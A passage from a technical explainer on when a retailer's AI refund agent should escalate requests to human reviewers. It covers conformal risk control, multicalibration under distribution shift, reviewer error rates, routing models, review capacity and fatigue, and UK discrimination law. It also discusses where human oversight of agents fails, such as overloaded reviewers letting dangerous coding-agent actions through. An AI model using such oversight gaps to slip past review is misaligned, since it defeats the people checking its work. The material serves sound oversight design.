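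The algorithm can also use the same weights to improve the estimate s. A poor estimate leads to more escalation, but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee requires no assumption about the tasks, which can change in any way. With high probability over the algorithm's own random choices, the missed-support error is at most α plus a margin that shrinks as useful reviews accumulate. With the settings above and 7,200 requests a year that review would improve, the margin after one year is 47 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the proven limit is 57%. In the experiments, the error came much closer to its target.

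### Results in four applications

The researchers tested the algorithm on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household-robot plans and competition mathematics. The support was, respectively, further clinical findings, database queries, facts about the home, and hints from a stronger model standing in for a human expert. The table shows the results for one of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when the model itself chose when to request support. The last column shows what its missed-support error would have been if it had requested support equally often but at random.

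| Task | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with support | Support would help | Asked for support | Missed-support error | Error if asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 49.8% | 76.5% | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Tables | 63.4% | 76.5% | 19.0% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 54.3% |
| Robot plans | 13.6% | 20.0% | 51.4% | 63.2% | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Mathematics | 90.8% | 92.2% | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |

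The model's decisions about when to request help were no better than chance on diagnosis. On mathematics, it requested help with 65% of the problems, although help would have improved only 4% of its answers.

The researchers then set the algorithm's target to each model's own missed-support error and compared how often each method asked for support. The error approached the target in all 12 combinations of model and task. Estimates learned from the task's text led to fewer requests than the model's own decisions in all 12, and estimates that corrected the model's stated confidence led to fewer in 11. Stated confidence without correction was unreliable and sometimes led to far more requests.

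These targets ranged from 10.8% to 71.4%, so the experiments don't show how well the algorithm works with strict limits. The missed-support error also doesn't count cases where support does harm. On diagnosis, support turned 10.6% of the answers from another model, Qwen2.5-7B, from wrong to right, but overall accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%. Support must therefore have turned about 11% of the answers from right to wrong.

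The guarantee is an average over time and across all tasks together. If 30 of the 600 requests that review would improve are not in English, the agent could miss all 30 and still meet the 10% target. The retailer could run a separate copy of the algorithm for non-English requests, but at the 10% target only about 3 of the 30 would be below the cutoff each month. Random review would find one of those about every six months, so the cutoff would adjust very slowly.

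### What random review costs in a small group

The same shortage of labels affects any check of a small group. As calculated earlier, showing that selective error is below 1% requires 299 reviewed requests with no errors. If the agent handles 100 of a group's requests a month and staff review 5% of them, the group yields 5 labels a month, and collecting 299 takes about five years.

| Group's requests handled alone each month | Labels a month at 5% | Time to collect 299 | Review rate needed to finish in six months |
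|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 years | 50% |
| 300 | 15 | 20 months | 17% |
| 3,000 | 150 | 2 months | 1.7% |

The retailer will probably change its model or its refund policy within five years and have to start again. It can instead review small groups at a higher rate. For the group with 100 requests, a rate of 50% means 45 extra reviews a month, which cost 225. When the retailer estimates the overall error rate, each request reviewed at 50% counts as 2, and each request reviewed at 5% counts as 20. It must record each request's review rate to calculate these weights later.

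A higher rate also affects customers. If staff review requests before the agent acts, half of this group has to wait. If they review afterwards, nobody waits, but the agent's mistakes have already happened.

### How far a change in tasks can raise the error rate

Even a perfectly random sample describes only the period in which staff collected it. Let P be the joint distribution of requests and outcomes in that period, and Q the distribution now. The total-variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability of any event:

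TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |Q(A) − P(A)|.

For a fixed rule, "the agent acts alone and is wrong" is one of these events, and its probability is the unreviewed-error rate. Therefore

new unreviewed-error rate ≤ old unreviewed-error rate + TV(P, Q).

This holds for every threshold, including one set from old labels. If conformal risk control kept the expected rate at or below α for the old population, and new requests are independent of the labelled ones, then the expected rate for the new population is at most α + TV(P, Q).

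If a new kind of fraud makes up 3% of requests and the rest are as before, the distance is at most 0.03, so an unreviewed-error rate of 1% can rise to at most 4%. Selective error can rise further if the agent acts on few requests. For example, suppose it used to act on 2,000 requests and get 20 wrong. If it now also acts on 300 fraudulent requests and gets them all wrong, its selective error rises from 1% to 13.9%.

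The bound is also weaker for a small group. If a group's share of requests stays at s, its unreviewed-error rate can rise by up to TV(P, Q)/s. For the 500 non-English requests, that is 0.03/0.05, or 60 percentage points, because all 300 fraudulent requests could be among them.

The retailer can't calculate the distance without new labels, because the distance includes changes in outcomes. For example, if the retailer shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, the messages may look the same, but an agent that follows the old policy will pay refunds that are no longer due.

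Changes in the requests are easier to detect. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested a gate that treats a prediction as at least 50% likely to be wrong when its inputs are far from the training data. Their model uses weather and river flow to predict whether water is too warm for salmon. At ten new river stations, the gate sent every case to review. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of the stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. The gate can't detect a change in outcomes when the inputs resemble the training data.

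The agent may change too, for example by learning from staff corrections. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) study robots that ask an expert for help when unsure and store the expert's corrections for later use. They report a proof that a limit on failed tasks can still hold as this memory grows. But they calibrate on tasks drawn from the same population the robot will face, so the result doesn't solve the problem of changing tasks.

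### When a multicalibrated score carries over

A score can remain reliable after some changes without any new labels. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, assume that the mix of cases changes but the chance of each outcome for a given case does not. Let w(x) be the factor by which requests like x have become more or less common. Then

E_new[y − p(x)] = E_old[w(x) (y − p(x))].

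The right-hand side is a multiaccuracy error, with the weight w(x) in place of group membership. If the score was multiaccurate for this weight within ε, its average in the new population is within ε of the agent's true accuracy there. The retailer doesn't have to know in advance which change will happen, as long as its list of weights includes the right one. If the list contains only an approximation of it, the possible error grows with the size of the mismatch.

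Suppose non-English requests grow from 5% to 15% of the total, with no other change in the mix. These requests then have a weight of 3, and the rest have a weight of about 0.89. If the score was multiaccurate within 0.003 for both groups, its average is now off by at most 3 × 0.003 + 0.89 × 0.003, or about 1.2 percentage points.

An escalation rule needs more than a correct average. The same equation applies to overconfidence among the requests in group g that the agent handles alone:

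E_new[g(x) 1{p(x) ≥ t} (p(x) − y)] = E_old[w(x) g(x) 1{p(x) ≥ t} (p(x) − y)].

The earlier bound on selective error therefore still holds if the score was multicalibrated for the product of w and g. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a more general theorem on how multicalibration transfers under this kind of change.

The guarantee can fail if the mix of requests within a group changes. Suppose Portuguese makes up a fifth of the non-English requests that score 0.95. The agent gets 75% of the Portuguese requests and all of the others right, so its accuracy is 95%, matching the score. If Portuguese grows to three-fifths, accuracy falls to 85%, although the agent is as good at each language as before. Listing Portuguese as a group would have prevented this failure.

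Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two American health surveys with about 20,000 people each. They used one survey to predict 15-year death rates in the other, whose participants were younger on average. The table shows the error in percentage points.

| Method | Everyone | Worst of 12 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate from the first survey | 10.1 | 18.6 |
| First survey, reweighted to match the second | 2.4 | 4.2 |
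| Ordinary random forest | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| Multicalibrated random forest | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The multicalibrated model did better than reweighting, even though its training used no information about the second survey. Another experiment, on voter turnout, showed that the choice of weights matters. A model multicalibrated with decision trees did well when a tree also described the change in population, but made considerable errors when the change followed a logistic formula.

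None of this covers a new refund policy, which changes the right action for the same request. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends multicalibration to such changes by using groups that depend on outcomes as well as features. The guarantee is weaker because no single score can be best under both the old and new policies. It ensures only that no adjustment based solely on the scores would improve them in the populations it covers.

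### Updating the score as outcomes arrive

Online multicalibration makes no assumption about how tasks change. The algorithm scores each request, observes whether the action was correct, and uses the result to score later requests. It is designed to keep the bias in every group, at every score level, small on average over the whole sequence.

For each group and score level v, a simple version of the algorithm keeps a running total of v − y, which is positive if the scores have been too high. Suppose a request arrives that belongs to two groups, non-English requests and requests for more than $1,000. The two groups' totals add up to −4 at a score of 0.90 and +6 at 0.95. The algorithm chooses 0.90 with probability 0.6 and 0.95 with probability 0.4, because 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 6 = 0.

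The sum of the squared totals then rises by less than 2 on average, whether the action is right or wrong. If the algorithm always chose 0.95 here, a wrong action would raise the sum by about 13. With enough score levels, this keeps the sum roughly proportional to the number of requests. Each total can then grow only about as fast as the square root of that number, so the average bias shrinks. This works even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, provided the adversary can't predict the random draws. The best online methods reach the 1/ε³ rate given earlier.

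The standard guarantee assumes that the algorithm receives every outcome, including those of requests the agent handled alone. If the retailer reviews requests at random, it can divide each update by the review probability and skip the update for unreviewed requests. The totals are still right on average, but much noisier. At a 5% review rate, the retailer needs roughly 20 times as many requests for the same accuracy at high scores.

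Outcomes may also arrive late, for example when a customer disputes a refusal after several weeks. Until then, the algorithm keeps scoring requests without that information. Even with immediate feedback, the guarantee applies over the whole period, so scores that were too high in November can offset scores that were too low in December. The retailer can prevent this by listing each month as a group, but each month then needs enough labels of its own.

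When the retailer knows a change is coming, it can act before the algorithm adapts. For example, it can send all affected requests to staff from the day a new return policy takes effect, and let the agent resume only when enough of the new cases have labels.

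## Whether human review helps in every group

The error limits described so far count an escalated request as safe, which is true only if reviewers are always right. Suppose the agent would get 8% of a group's requests wrong, but the staff who review them get 10% wrong. If the retailer escalates 100 of these requests, the agent's unreviewed errors fall from 8 to zero, but customers receive 10 wrong decisions instead of 8. The retailer can therefore meet its limit in every group and still make decisions worse in one of them.

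### Adding the reviewer's errors to the cost rule

Let h(x) be the probability that a reviewer decides request x wrongly, and suppose a wrong decision costs 100 whoever makes it. Acting alone costs the same as before, 100 × (1 − p(x)) on average, but escalating now costs 5 + 100 × h(x) instead of 5. Escalating is cheaper when

1 − p(x) > 5/100 + h(x).

Human review helps only if the agent's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by at least the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. If few of the staff read group B's language well, reviewers may make more errors in that group, and the agent's chance of error would then have to be higher for review to help.

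| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's chance of error | 2% | 10% |
| Escalate if the agent's chance of error exceeds | 7% | 15% |
| Confidence threshold | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Cost of acting when the agent's chance of error is 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of escalating the same request | 7 | 15 |

A request with a 10% chance of agent error should go to staff if it comes from group A but not if it comes from group B. No single threshold on the score can do this, even if the score is perfectly multicalibrated, because the score measures only the agent's chance of error.

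The retailer also has to measure its reviewers' errors in each group. A senior clerk could decide a random sample of reviewed requests again. With 200 requests from a group, the retailer can estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 4 percentage points. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known-bad outputs among the real ones and counting how many of them the reviewers catch. That takes less work, but it doesn't detect when a reviewer overturns a correct proposal.

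Yu and colleagues prove that reviewing a fixed set of cases raises accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the model on that set. In their river study, a missed warm day counted as 100 times as bad as a review, so the policy escalated many days on which the model was probably right. The model's accuracy on the escalated days was 93.05%, slightly above its overall 92.7%. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, and those with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. This requirement, like the break-even accuracy that Chatrath and colleagues calculated for clinical audits, applies to the average over all escalated cases, so reviewers can meet it overall and fall short in one group.

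### When the queue changes the reviewers

The cost rule treats h(x) as fixed, but reviewers' accuracy can depend on which cases they receive. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed that common escalation methods send reviewers a disproportionate share of some kinds of cases. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer diagnosis made up 3.21% of the training images. Methods that sent about 10% of all images to people sent 38% to 48% of the images with that diagnosis.

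The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 escalated galaxy images each. Participants whose images came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than participants with a more balanced set, whichever class it was. Exploratory analysis suggests that they expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. Similarly, a clerk who has refused twenty refunds in a row might pay the next one because another refusal seems unlikely. The participants were not experts, so the effect on experienced staff could be smaller. Still, the retailer should measure reviewers' errors under the escalation rule it uses, and again when the rule changes.

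### What the routing model has to know

To apply the cost rule, the retailer needs a model that estimates where reviewers do better than the agent. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, work out how precise this routing model has to be. The model sorts requests into cells and estimates the fraction of each cell's requests that reviewers get right. Reviews are free in this setting, so the model escalates a cell if this estimate is higher than the agent's confidence, which is the same throughout the cell.

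Let D be the set of requests on which a reviewer is more likely to be right than the agent. The theorem assumes that the estimates are calibrated in every cell and that exact ties never occur. The routing model then makes the fewest possible errors if and only if every cell lies entirely inside D or entirely outside it. The proof is short:

1. Both the estimate and the agent's confidence are constant in a cell, so the whole cell goes to the same party.
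2. If the cell lies entirely inside D, reviewers' average accuracy there is above the agent's confidence, so the model correctly escalates. If it lies entirely outside D, the model correctly lets the agent act.
3. If the cell is mixed, some of its requests go to the wrong party. Each adds to the error rate by the difference between the two parties' accuracies.

Suppose a cell has 100 requests from group A and 100 from group B, and the agent is right on 92% of each. Reviewers are right on 98% in A and 90% in B, an average of 94%, so the model escalates all 200 and reviewers make 12 errors. If the cell were split by group, staff would handle A and the agent would handle B, with 10 errors in total. Calibration over the whole cell isn't enough, for the same reason that overall calibration can hide a bad subgroup. (A review cost of 5 only moves the boundary of D, so the argument still applies.)

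The more specialised the reviewers' knowledge, the finer the cells have to be. In the extreme case, the routing model predicts when reviewers are right so accurately that it could nearly replace them.

Reviewers may also use information that the system doesn't have, such as what they learn from a phone call with the carrier. Suppose some requests are identical in the system's data, and the agent is right on 92% of them whether or not the carrier can be reached. Reviewers are right 99% of the time for the 80% of requests where they can reach the carrier, and 70% of the time for the rest. Their average is 93.2%, so the routing model escalates all of these requests. A model with data on which carriers can be reached would escalate only those requests, and accuracy would rise to 97.6%. More labelled data can't close this gap of 4.4 percentage points, because the data doesn't include that information.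 The gap disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the agent or the reviewer is more accurate.

### Combining the two opinions

Nalisnick and colleagues suggest combining the person's answer with the model's when people know a lot that the system doesn't. Their experiments test this approach, not routing. A standard method treats the person's answer as new evidence and updates the model's probability with Bayes' rule. If the model puts the chance that a refund is due at 90%, and a clerk who is right nine times in ten agrees, the combined probability is 98.8%. But if the clerk used only evidence the model had already used, the probability is still 90%.

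The results fit this account. One experiment combined an image classifier's predictions with answers from a dataset of 28,997 classifications by 145 people, who saw the same images as the classifier. The best-calibrated version of the classifier never gave the best combined predictions. In another experiment, on skin lesions, a simulated expert saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the classifier saw only the image. In this case, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best combined predictions. However, combining opinions requires a person to look at every request, so it saves the retailer no reviews.

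In a simulation where the person answered only "due" or "not due", the combined predictions were calibrated in the groups the model could distinguish, but off by an average of 9 to 14 percentage points in the groups the person could distinguish. Such an answer doesn't convey how sure the person is.

### Calibration to the reviewer's own confidence

Reviewers who see the agent's score have to decide how far to trust it, and an ordinary calibrated score can mislead them. Suppose the agent estimates the chance that a refund is due, and a reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the estimate. The table shows how many refunds are actually due.

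| Agent's estimate | Reviewer unsure | Reviewer confident it is due | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 165 of 300 (55%) | 75 of 100 (75%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| 0.80 | 54 of 120 (45%) | 266 of 280 (95%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

The estimates are perfectly calibrated overall, but in cases where the reviewer is unsure, refunds are due less often when the estimate is higher. This can happen if the reviewer's doubts come from something the agent missed. A reviewer who sensibly trusts higher estimates more will rank these cases in the wrong order.

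Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, call the two kinds of confidence aligned if the chance of the outcome never falls when either rises. They measure misalignment by the largest such fall, which is 10 percentage points here. Multicalibration with the reviewer's confidence levels as the groups can repair it. The four cells in the table would then have estimates of 0.55, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.95.

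The researchers tested this with 703 participants in a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a calibrated AI estimate and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards players saw. In games where the first guess was poor, players in the better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. But the cards also differed between these groups, so alignment may not explain the whole gap.

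A cleaner comparison kept the cards the same and used data from 302 other players to multicalibrate the AI's estimates. The largest fall shrank from 20 to 12 percentage points, and players made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was right but weak when that guess was wrong.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, ask how quickly a person could learn when to trust the AI. With j levels of human confidence, k possible AI estimates and T decisions, the total loss compared with the best policy can be at least of order √(jkT) for any way of learning. With perfect alignment, the loss is at most of order √(jT log T), however many estimates the AI uses, because the best policy then has one cutoff for each level of human confidence. Each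 outcome therefore helps to locate a cutoff, instead of giving information about only one combination of human confidence and AI estimate.

They ran learning algorithms on recorded data from the card game and four other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm. Algorithms learned faster when they assumed that a higher AI estimate meant a higher chance of the outcome, in every case except predicting income from census data, where that assumption clearly failed. The experiments did not measure how fast people learn. Both papers assume that a person makes every decision, so they can help the retailer decide what to show reviewers, but not which requests to escalate.

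### Limited review time

Equal error limits can send a much larger share of one group's requests to staff. Suppose a 2% limit in each group lets the agent handle 80% of the 9,500 English requests but only 40% of the 500 others. Staff then receive 1,900 English requests and 300 non-English ones, so a customer who doesn't write in English is three times as likely to wait for a person. Casacuberta and Kanade's multigroup condition limits escalation in each group relative to an error-free rule, but doesn't account for how much reviewers have time to do.

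If staff can review only 2,000 requests a month, 200 of the 2,200 must be handled without their review. Yu and colleagues show that the policy with the lowest expected loss ranks requests by how much review would reduce that loss and escalates from the top. For a request with a 20% chance of agent error, review reduces the expected loss by 20 − 5 − 2 = 13 in group A but only 20 − 5 − 10 = 5 in group B. Group B therefore loses its reviews first because its reviewers make more errors, not because the agent serves it better. The ranking treats reviewers' error rates as fixed, but hiring someone who reads the language well enough to cut the error rate to 2% would reduce the expected loss by 8 on every request reviewed in group B.

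A full queue can also be described as a higher price for review. *Queue & AI* (2026) derives this price from the delay each review causes for the tasks behind it. If congestion raises the effective price from 5 to 8, the 7% cutoff rises to 10% and the 15% cutoff rises to 18%. But handing requests back to the agent can break the 2% limits. A retailer that wants to stay within those limits has to add reviewers or let customers wait longer.

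Giving reviewers more actions than they can handle doesn't solve the problem either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the review of 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 50 reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Escalating every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 72% of actions, the best rate, let 22% through. This result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which no one has yet measured for real reviewers of agents' actions.

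There is little evidence on how these effects combine. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks in medical imaging don't jointly evaluate escalation, clinicians' workload and fairness between groups.

### Escalation as possible discrimination

A group that waits longer may also have a legal complaint. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses how UK law applies to systems that withhold uncertain predictions from the person making the decision. In its lending example, applicants from under-represented groups get uncertain predictions more often, so loan officers more often decide their applications without the model's prediction. These applicants wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get.

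Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or disability, at a particular disadvantage. The rule is then lawful only if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues accept that reducing wrong decisions is a plausible aim. But the company would have to show that unaided human judgment reduces them, and that less discriminatory alternatives would not be enough. The alternatives they list are recalibration, separate thresholds for each group and "selective friction", which always shows the prediction and adds a warning when it is uncertain.

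They think friction is legally preferable because it keeps everyone in the same process, but they are unsure whether it improves decisions. They cite evidence that most human overrides of a model are no better than random or favour groups that are already better off.

The retailer's two tracks differ more than the lender's, since the agent handles one of them with no person involved. Multicalibration could help the retailer's defence, because Sargeant and colleagues argue that a claim is stronger when the disadvantage comes from miscalibration that the company could have corrected. Separate thresholds may also carry a risk, since treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic is direct discrimination, for which the law allows almost no justification.

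### The case for unequal escalation rates

Unequal abstention rates can be right when one group's tasks are harder. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studies models that predict whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly. The models abstained on 15% to 18% of cases for pupils in Years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for Years 9 to 11. The paper attributes the difference mostly to harder questions in the later years and doesn't treat it as unfair.

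Forcing equal escalation rates could hurt the group it is meant to help. To cut the rate for non-English requests from 60% to 20%, the retailer would have to let the agent decide 200 more of them. If the agent gets 15% of these wrong and reviewers get 2% wrong, the group receives 30 wrong decisions instead of 4. Raising the rate for English requests to 60% instead would add 3,800 reviews a month and cost 19,000.

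This argument holds only if review helps the group. If reviewers also got 15% of the 200 requests wrong, those customers would wait without getting more accurate decisions. The argument also doesn't justify a gap caused by scores that are too low, which the retailer can correct. The review cost of 5 covers only staff time. If the retailer adds 3 for each customer's wait, the cutoffs again rise to 10% and 18%.

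The retailer can test the argument on the escalated requests that a senior clerk has decided again. For each group, it can compare the reviewers' error rate with that of the agent's original proposals, and weigh the difference against how long those customers waited.
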